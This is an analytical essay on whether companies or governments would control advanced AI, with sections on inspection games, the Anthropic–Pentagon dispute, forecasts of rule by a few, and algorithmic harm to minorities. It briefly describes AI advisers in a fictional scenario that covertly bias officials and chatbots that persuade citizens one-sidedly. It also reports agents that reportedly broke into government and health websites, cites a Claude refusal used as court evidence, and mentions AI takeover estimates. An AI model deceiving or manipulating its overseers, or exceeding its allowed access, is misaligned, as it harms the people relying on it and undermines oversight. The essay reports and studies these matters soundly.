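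In the 1770s almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons, which was supposed to supervise the company, held its shares or took its money. AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single Democratic primary in New York, according to Mukunda, though they backed competing candidates.

The East India Company never ruled Britain, and it depended on a charter that the British state could change. When it needed a loan to avoid bankruptcy in 1773, Parliament attached conditions. In 1784 ministers gained control of its political decisions, and in 1813 it lost its monopoly of trade with India. An uprising that began among the company's own Indian soldiers in 1857 led Britain to nationalise it and take over its lands and army. Parliament needed 85 years to take control, and it had that long because the company wasn't becoming many times stronger each year. A company with an automated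 army also wouldn't face the danger of a revolt by its soldiers.

When the British government took control of India from the East India Company, Indians gained no vote over who ruled them. British ministers replaced the shareholders' directors, but they answered to voters in Britain. Millions of Indians died in famines over the following decades. If the American government took over American AI companies, people in other countries that depend on their AI could likewise have no vote over who controls it.

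Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* likens the rocket company SpaceX to the East India Company and claims that outsiders have even less control over it. That seems wrong, since SpaceX has no army and needs government licences to launch its rockets. The column is more convincing about states' dependence on SpaceX, because a state whose soldiers communicate through the company's satellites will hesitate to withdraw those licences.

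### Should governments build AGI themselves?

Forethought's case for a government-led project starts from the possibility that whoever builds AGI first will govern the world, even if nobody planned it.

1. The builders must decide whose instructions the AGI will follow when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious answer is the project's own governing board.
2. If AGI then rapidly improves AI, the project soon has a superintelligence. With it, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a similar system.
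3. The board can then share its power or keep it, and nobody can force it to choose either.

If that could happen, Forethought would rather have a government lead the project than a company. Company boards were never designed to hold political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with it or ignore it. Democratic governments have more experience of holding power and a better claim to it. Forethought also expects a government to step in once a company gets close, so an official project planned in advance would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

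It favours a coalition of democracies over a single country, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. Each member would have a fixed number of votes, roughly in proportion to its size. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. One vote per person would let a country gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years so that members could negotiate a better one. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible guarantees of their independence, partly to discourage them from stealing the system or bombing the project.

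Forethought holds these views weakly. It says only that the danger of an accidental world government makes such a project more desirable, since other considerations might outweigh this one. Its reasons for leaving out most countries are debatable. One is that the United States would probably refuse to join a global democracy. Another is that in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the likely member states.

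Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. Comparing ratios makes the second step look small, but it would add more than seven billion people, who are unlikely to think it matters less than the first.

Nationalisation could also concentrate power. Today, governments have armies but must rent the best AI from companies, which have no armies. A government that owned the leading system would have both. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch considered partial or full nationalisation much more likely than company rule, and also worrying. Under nationalisation, the executive branch might decide which goals AI systems are trained to follow and which models the public may use.

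Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised a similar objection on CBS in September. He said that a single government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could" and that he would prefer joint oversight by several democratically elected governments. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that a democratic process would first ask whether anyone should build such AI at all. Amodei has an interest in the answer because nationalisation would put his company under state control, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

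The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gives some support to both sides. It was so secret that Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned the main facts only after he became president in April 1945. Yet a year later Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission and set up a congressional committee to oversee that commission. An AGI project might be harder to bring back under control, because it could run with far fewer people who might reveal it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak.

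The effect of nationalisation therefore depends largely on which part of the government controls the project. Nationalisation might spread power if the legislature can read the project's files and cut its budget. But if the project answers only to the president, nationalisation removes the companies' ability to say no without adding another check.

### When the two sides join forces

A government can combine its power with a company's without seizing the company. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes a fictional scenario in which the American government, afraid of losing to China, puts all AI development under a secret council of officials and company leaders. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

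Three years later, AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president wants to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States, and he drops the idea. The advisers subtly favour Apex, but less advanced systems can't detect the bias. Citizens who ask their chatbots about the merger get persuasive arguments for it, because the two merging companies make those chatbots. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright but don't need to.

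Apex never has a majority, but it controls what the other six members know, and an election would not change that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Hadshar describes a version in which the candidate who promises voters the best material benefits wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

The partners could also fall out. A president might nationalise the company, or the company might help another candidate. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) gives one reason they might stay allied. Large technology companies and populist movements both distrust regulators and independent courts, though for different reasons, so each gains when the other weakens those institutions.

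### An autocracy in the lead

In an autocracy, a company has much less chance of overtaking the state. In November 2020, days after the billionaire Jack Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators, the authorities halted the stock-market launch of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. A ruler who considered an AI company dangerous would probably treat it more harshly.

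In an autocracy, the ruler already has the police, the informers and the data, so he could use AI against opponents without first dismantling courts or parliaments. Automation would also weaken the generals and party leaders, the main people able to remove him. Foreigners have even less influence over him than his subjects do. RAND's future scenarios treat a strong China mainly as a problem for American power, but if an autocracy gained a decisive lead, citizens of working democracies could also come under rulers they never chose.

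An autocracy might not have to develop the best AI system itself. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from American companies. If so, it would have fuller access to the best models than the American government has.

### How rivals check and excuse one another

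Competition gives customers another supplier and officials a second system for checking the first. Hadshar notes that powerful people also have their own reasons to stop a rival from taking over. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until the leading country shared its system. This pressure might preserve a balance of power, but it could also start a war.

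But an owner can also cite a rival as a reason to escape scrutiny. In Hadshar's story, fear of China justifies the secret council and then the merger. Safety tests can suffer too. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

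A table with invented numbers shows when rivals would accept scrutiny anyway. Each year, two AI owners, A and B, decide whether to let in inspectors, who slow them down. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B accepts inspection | B avoids inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts inspection | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A avoids inspection | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single year, avoiding inspection pays more whatever the rival does, so both avoid it and get 1. This is the trap that the American states fall into in "Silicon Blackmail". But rivals usually meet again. Suppose each accepts inspection until it catches the other cheating, and never again after that. If d is the chance that the rivalry lasts another year, an owner that always accepts can expect

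3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

An owner that cheats gets 5 that year and 1 every year after, which is worth 5 + d / (1 − d) in total. Accepting is worth at least as much if d is 50% or more.

That result depends on inspectors catching a cheat within a year, and the agreement can fail if they take longer. If cheating stays hidden for k years, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5, so the chance of another year must be at least 71% when k is two and 87% when k is five.

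The threat of future punishment also fails to deter an owner who could win permanent control with one secret sprint. With d at 90%, lasting restraint is worth 30 in total. Suppose the owner values permanent control at 50 and a failed attempt at zero, and thinks a sprint has a 70% chance of success. The sprint is then worth 35 on average, more than restraint. Inspectors would have to prevent the sprint here or make it less likely to succeed, because once it had succeeded, detecting it would be too late.

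Restraint becomes easier if racing is also dangerous for the racer. Suppose an owner that avoids inspection while its rival accepts might lose control of its own AI, which lowers its expected gain from 5 to 2. The owner then does better by accepting inspection if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to accept. Convincing evidence of the danger could therefore help, as could an open inspection that shows each side what the other is doing.

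The risk of theft also makes restraint harder. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned that if a company with poor security built very powerful AI and then delayed using it for safety reasons, somebody might well steal it in the meantime. The company would forgo the benefits of its system while a rival used it.

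The table leaves out the public. A and B could also agree to keep inspectors away from both, or to write weak rules together, and each might gain more than 3. Cooperation between AI owners protects citizens only if outsiders can check the terms.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought openly over who may limit the use of AI. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

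The talks failed, and on 3 March the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic challenged both decisions and got opposite results.

| | California court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | An "adversary" might compromise a security system | "Any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product |
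| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Reason for the ban | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that both cases rested on the same facts and record. The appeals court found that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during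 an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, applied only to suppliers with hostile intentions.

The government can reasonably object that a democracy might not want a supplier whom nobody elected to decide which lawful operations its army can carry out. But "all lawful purposes" protects people only as far as the law does, and surveillance laws written before modern AI may allow monitoring that was once too expensive to apply to everyone. Anthropic's terms would have set limits on the state that the legislature had not.

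The appeals ruling makes such limits riskier for other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by 13 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but contractors still face legal risk if they rely on its models in Pentagon work.

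The state was clearly the stronger side in this dispute. It could exclude Anthropic partly because other companies sold similar systems, including OpenAI, which had its own Pentagon contract. Still, the Pentagon set a deadline of 30 September, almost seven months after the ban, for ending all its work with Anthropic. A government with only one adequate supplier would have found the same decision much harder. Competition between the companies kept the state from depending on any one of them, but it also weakened Anthropic's attempt to restrain the state.

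### An accord without an outside supervisor

The American government was far more accommodating to the industry as a whole. At a White House lunch on 29 September, President Donald Trump and leaders of the largest AI companies signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". Görgen reports that it encourages companies to adopt internal controls, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their AI, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said is each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for breaking the accord. Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues.

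Görgen argues that this turned self-regulation into state policy. He is a critic writing commentary, but the terms he reports leave the checking to the companies. Events that summer suggest why relying on companies' own checks might fail. OpenAI didn't notice that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator until researchers at an independent laboratory discovered it. OpenAI also learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian health portal, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September.

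Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would define how companies report such incidents. They hope to launch it by early 2027. The payoff table can't be used to judge this kind of agreement, because the companies could settle on strict common rules or on weak ones that suit all three.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. The order defines the new term the same way the law defines artificial intelligence, so American officials who speak of super intelligence may mean ordinary software rather than the far more capable AI that Forethought writes about.

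Trump had also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without saying what powers it would have. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). A body led by an intelligence chief could see secret evidence that an ordinary regulator could not. It would also answer to the president, so it could constrain the companies without limiting his power.

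The United States and China moved slightly towards restraint. On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel may help each side judge what the other is doing, but neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its AI companies, so either could still race in secret.

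Congress may become a stronger check after the November elections. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. But Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto them. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for it, it would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A president allied with the companies can therefore block rules that a clear majority of the legislature wants.

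### How likely is rule by a few?

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, tries to put numbers on these cases. The post, which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company.

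Routes involving only the leader of an AI company come to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. This presumably excludes alliances with a head of government, which nonplus lists separately. Like Forethought, nonplus reasons that a company must first get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment, which rules out futures in which AI itself takes over. To get the chance that all of this happens, one has to multiply by the chances of both conditions. With 80% for superintelligence and 50% for solved alignment, chosen only as examples, the result is

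0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%, of which the company-leader routes make up about 3%. The answer depends heavily on the examples. With 50% and 30%, the total falls to about 3%, and with 95% and 80% it rises to about 17%. None of these totals includes futures in which a few people take control with less advanced AI, as the Silicon Blackmail companies begin to do.

nonplus describes the ranges around the estimates as wide. They combine gut estimates with a simple model that also runs on gut estimates, so the decimal places in the multiplication add no real precision.

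Other forecasts are hard to compare because most of them concern different events.

| Source | What it estimates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future, given superintelligence and solved alignment | 23% |
| *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post | Stable autocracy is where the current path leads by default | Over 50% |
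| Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* | AI takes over, if people build it as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
| Christiano, as thezvi reports | Within a year, on the current path, there is a superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo, in an interview with Rodriguez | A good future with international coordination and democratic choice of AI's values | 25–30% |

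The forum post's figure looks much higher than nonplus's, but it covers autocracies of any size and assumes no change of course. In its author's simulation, society's time to respond runs out around 2027, and the author expects parts of the argument to be wrong. Christiano's coin flip is about AI that escapes its owners, so adding it to nonplus's 23% would make no sense. It could serve as a pessimistic guide to the alignment condition, though AI might fail to take over even if nobody fully solves alignment.

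Expert surveys help more with predicting when AI will advance than with predicting its political effects. Hadshar cites top AI researchers' estimate of a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all human tasks by 2047. The figure comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. When Grace's team asked about machines taking over all *occupations*, the 50% date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap suggests that the wording strongly affects the answers.

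The survey also asked how much concern various dangers deserve, and 73% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This shows how important respondents consider the danger, but not how likely they think it is that such rulers will succeed or that they will be only a handful of people.

The estimates that distinguish between companies and states come from a small circle. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, which also published *AGI and World Government* and the study of AI-enabled coups she wrote with Davidson and Finnveden. Forethought's newsletter carried nonplus's figures. They all consider governments more likely than companies to end up in control. Good arguments support this view, but it is closer to one considered opinion than to several independent ones.

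## What would happen to minorities?

Forecasts of rule by a few people usually treat everyone else as a single public with the same things to lose. But a people with its own language, a religious community or people with a rare disability could fare much worse than their neighbours under the same ruler, even if nobody in power disliked them. There are four ways this could happen:

- a policy can raise a country's total score while a small group loses;
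- predictions are often worse for groups about whom there is little good data;
- surveillance makes a group cheap to single out;
- the courts, rights and coalition bargains that protect small groups can lose their force.

### A higher total and ten people worse off

Suppose the system in the composite country considers closing a clinic whose staff speak a minority language and spending the money on a bigger hospital. Out of every 100 people affected, 90 gain 2 units of well-being each and 10 lose 10 units each. The total changes by

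(90 × 2) − (10 × 10) = +80

so a system that maximises the total closes the clinic. Its code doesn't need to mention language at all.

Smaller groups are easier to sacrifice to raise the total. If n of the 100 people lose 10 units each and the rest gain 2 each, the total changes by 200 − 12n, so it rises if 16 people lose and falls if 17 do.

Economists' standard defence of such policies is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If each of the 90 gave up 1.2 units, the ten would receive 10.8 each, and each of the 100 people would be 0.8 units better off. But this defence doesn't require the winners to pay, and money may not make up for losing the only doctor who speaks a patient's language.

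Now give the system a second option, which keeps the clinic, improves the hospital slightly and leaves everyone 0.5 units better off.

| How the system chooses | Close the clinic | Keep the clinic | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up all gains and losses | 80 | 50 | Close |
| Counts the ten people's units double | −20 | 55 | Keep |
| Looks only at whoever does worst | −10 | 0.5 | Keep |
| Bars any plan that costs someone more than 3 units | Not allowed | 50 | Keep |

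Counting the ten people's units about 1.3 times as much as everyone else's would be enough to save the clinic. The stricter rules have drawbacks. For example, a system that bars large losses would have to keep the clinic even if closing it gained the other 90 people 200 units each.

A right that works as a limit also has a shadow price, like the limit on nurses in the town's health plan. Here it lowers the total score by 30 points. The system could report that figure to the cabinet every year, and ministers might start to ask whether the limit had to be 3.

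Data can't show which of the four methods is right, just as it can't exempt majority voting from Arrow's theorem. In a constitutional democracy, parliament can debate the weights, and a court can enforce the limit against the majority. In the composite country, a few ministers and company directors chose the weights and would also decide whether to have a limit.

### When cost stands in for need

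A system that measures its goal badly can disadvantage a group even when everyone agrees on the goal. American hospitals use software to find patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had rare access to one tool's data, its predictions and patients' later outcomes. Science News' *Bias in a common health care algorithm disproportionately hurts black patients* identifies the tool as Impact Pro.

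The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. For its care programme, the hospital automatically selected the 3% of patients with the highest scores and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

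The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, and its forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor patients' difficulty getting to a doctor, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap, the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed compared with White patients.

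Doctors could correct the scores but changed little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same score ranges would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

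The study covers one product at one hospital, plus the manufacturer's check, but a government could easily make the same mistake. Police data record the crimes that police notice, which depends on where they patrol. If the cabinet's formula measured health by hospital spending, a group that rarely reached a hospital would appear very healthy.

### Too few people to learn from

The hospital had plenty of data on Black patients. Other errors arise because a group is small or rarely appears in the records. Suppose a system is right about 97% of the majority and only 57% of a minority that makes up a twentieth of the population. Its overall accuracy is

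(0.95 × 97%) + (0.05 × 57%) = 95%

which a minister might reasonably consider excellent.

Differences of this size do occur. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In December 2025 the British Home Office published tests of the software that police use to search their national database of faces. On one setting, it wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* also cites studies in which models that predicted deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks worked less well for poorer patients.

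The usual remedy is to collect more data about the group, but a language community of 500 people can't supply the records of 50,000 patients. More detailed files on its members would also make them easier to find if a later government turned against them.

### Cheap to single out

If officials in the composite country spent one hour on each of its thirty million people to find the members of a minority, the search would take about 17,000 officials a full year. A query in a database that links tax, health and phone records could find them in minutes.

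A government that targets a minority may use data that looked harmless when an earlier government collected it. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion for routine administration. The German occupiers used these registers to find Jews. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, compared with about a quarter in France, though historians also attribute this gap to differences in how the Germans ran the two countries.

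The best-documented modern case is in Xinjiang, in western China. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a program that collects data on residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered a copy of the mobile app that connects officials to it. The app prompted them to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, for example, or who had stopped using a smartphone. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live under the wider crackdown, and Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps.

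A leaked list later gave details of more than 2,000 detainees in Aksu prefecture. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020), the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) had apparently flagged them, and officials then assessed them and sent them to the camps. South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang* reports that the grounds included lawful travel and personal relationships.

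Even an honest search for a few dangerous people would mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose 1,300 of the 13 million were planning violence, and a program correctly classified 99% of the plotters and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 1,287 plotters and about 130,000 innocent people, so 99% of those flagged would be innocent. The program would be nearly useless to a government that had to justify each arrest in court, but a government that already suspected the whole group might not mind the errors.

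The app and the list show how officials selected people, but can't show how many of those people the authorities would have detained without the software. China calls the camps vocational training centres. Its leaders had decided on a crackdown before any program selected anyone, so the case is evidence that data makes persecution easier and more thorough, not that it creates the wish to persecute. The Chinese study of facial recognition suggests that police use of such tools may also make it harder for the targeted group to protest.

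### When the protections fail

Small groups in a democracy sometimes gain protection because politicians need their votes. In 2012 the party of the Danish minority in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein won three of 69 seats, which gave a new coalition its majority of one. The coalition then restored equal funding for pupils at Danish schools, which the previous government had cut. A ruler who doesn't need a majority would have no reason to make such a bargain.

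Courts and rights are supposed to protect even groups with no parliamentary seats to bargain with, but in the Netherlands they failed thousands of families for years. From 2013 the tax authorities used a model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefits. The model used citizenship as one risk factor and gave higher scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). A high score stopped the family's payments and sent the case to an official, who couldn't see the reasons for the score.

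The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, so they gained by treating mistakes as fraud. A missing signature could be enough for them to reclaim everything a family had received. If they labelled a parent a fraudster and wanted more than €3,000 back, they assumed without checking that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Those parents then lost the right to repay in instalments. When parents asked which document was missing or wrong, they often got no answer.

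The repayment rule would have hurt poor families most even if the scores had been unbiased. The state paid up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and a third for high-income families. For €15,000 of childcare, a poor family could therefore have to repay €14,400 and a rich one €5,000.

By mid-2021 some 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 people were wrongly accused, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Nature's *To make AI fair, here’s what we must learn to do* reports that 25,000 parents were harmed and more than 1,000 children went into foster care. Amnesty International attributes only part of the harm to the algorithm, because the harsh laws and debt collection methods also did great damage.

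The Netherlands had free elections, a free press and independent judges throughout. Four advisory councils warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The highest administrative court nevertheless upheld the strict repayment rule until October 2019. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and several journalists eventually exposed the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Voters then made the prime minister's party the largest again, and the same four parties formed the next government.

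A working democracy can wrong a minority for years, and the majority may do little to punish the government for it. But the parents found people with the power to demand documents and force a change of policy. They would probably have done worse under centralised governance, because the tax authorities showed little sign of stopping on their own.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Two years before the cabinet fell, officials in Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model meant to avoid such discrimination. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, to decide which applications investigators should look at. The city left out nationality, gender and age, chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

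When Amsterdam tested the first version of its welfare fraud algorithm on real applications, whether it was fair depended on how fairness was measured, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
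| Share of blameless applicants whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The measures conflict because a larger share of non-Dutch applications were labelled as worth investigating in the data. Calculated from the table, the shares were about 60% for non-Dutch applications and 47% for Dutch ones. Those labels depended on investigators' judgement and may themselves have been biased.

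When groups differ this much, no imperfect model can satisfy every measure at once. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another have made serious errors. In each group, a model catches 80% of these people, and a third of its flags are wrong. In the first group, it correctly flags 48 people and wrongly flags 24, or 60% of the 40 who made no serious errors. In the second, it correctly flags 32 and wrongly flags 16, or 27% of the 60 who made no serious errors.

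The city chose to equalise the second measure in the table, so that every group would bear the same share of wrongful investigations. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and people without children grew.

From June to August 2023, the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at identifying those who should be investigated. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

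Officials, not the people affected, had chosen the definition of fairness. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the officials to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it asked them to abandon the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Elected city council members first heard of the project in March 2023, after staff had been working on it for years.

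In 2025 public agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia were still using similar algorithms, which appeared to flag certain groups too often, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. Amnesty International had warned in late 2024 that Danish welfare recipients risked discrimination and excessive monitoring, according to Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that one Danish algorithm tries to detect people who falsely claim to be single, partly by looking for "unusual" living patterns. Such a program could classify a home with three generations as unusual, although such homes are ordinary in many immigrant families.

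In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times (2026) reported. The researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that adjusting a model cannot rule out discrimination in advance, because discrimination becomes clear only after it has happened. She would rather address its causes.

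### Neglect by companies, suspicion by states

A company that owned the leading AI system would probably be more likely to neglect a minority than to attack it. Suppose adapting its health service to a small language costs £1 million a year and each speaker brings in £20 of profit. The company needs 50,000 speakers to break even, so a community of 5,000 will have to use the service in a language it knows less well. The hospital software fits this pattern, since its maker designed it to predict cost, which its customers wanted to know.

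A state may care less about profit and more about loyalty. If it suspects a religious or ethnic group of sympathising with a foreign enemy, it has a reason to pay for monitoring that group, which a shop or hospital would not. Xinjiang is the clearest example. If a company and a state worked together, they could combine the two dangers, with officials choosing the targets and the company supplying the search technology without asking who they are.

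The division is far from strict. The Dutch tax authorities neither sought a profit for shareholders nor accused anyone of disloyalty, and companies do build surveillance tools when police pay for them. None of these cases involved AGI or a single owner whom nobody could remove. They are evidence that today's software can leave some groups neglected and help officials pursue others. The prediction that an AI owner would neglect or pursue groups on a much larger scale is an inference from motives.

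### Are elected majorities any kinder?

Minorities also have good reason to fear voters. In 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters approved a ban on new minarets, when about one in twenty people in the country was Muslim. Voting can even protect a minority less well than an optimiser that maximises total welfare. If 51 people each gain 1 unit of welfare from a policy and 49 each lose 10, a majority vote would pass it, but the optimiser would reject it because the total is −439.

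Unelected rulers have sometimes protected minorities against hostile majorities. In 1598, Henry IV of France gave Protestants the right to worship in many places, though much of the Catholic majority would have refused. His grandson Louis XIV revoked that right in 1685, and around 200,000 Protestants fled. A right that depends on one ruler's goodwill can end with the next ruler. An AI owner's successor would also inherit a list of everyone the right had protected.

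Algorithms have one advantage over officials, because researchers can run the same test on them a million times. Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause of the bias and removed most of it by changing what the software predicted. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a newer method to the same problem of using cost as a proxy for need, and detected the biased target with data on just 1,024 patients. No one can retrain a department of caseworkers as quickly as researchers can change software. Amsterdam found that its own staff wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, but it went back to relying on them and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

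But someone has to be allowed to test these models for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French benefits agency had never audited its own model for bias. In other investigations, the journalists fought for more than a year to obtain the material needed for such tests, while Amsterdam handed it over at once. Under centralised governance, a model's owner could audit it thoroughly and keep the results secret, or use them to discriminate more precisely.

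### One set of moral views

Some minorities are groups of people who share an unusual moral belief, and they are sometimes right. In 1688, when nearly every government accepted slavery, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against it. Britain did not pass a law abolishing slavery in most of its empire until 1833. If a handful of rulers had fixed the world's moral rules in 1688 and had machines to enforce them, the protest would probably have changed nothing.

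Suppose one person in 10,000 holds a view that everyone would come to accept after enough thought. The chance that a randomly chosen group of rulers includes at least one such person is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

where N is the number of rulers. It is 0.1% for ten rulers, 63% for 10,000 and over 99% for 50,000. Real rulers would do worse than random ones, since the leaders of one company or one cabinet tend to think alike. They might also spend their days among employees and chatbots that have every reason to agree with them.

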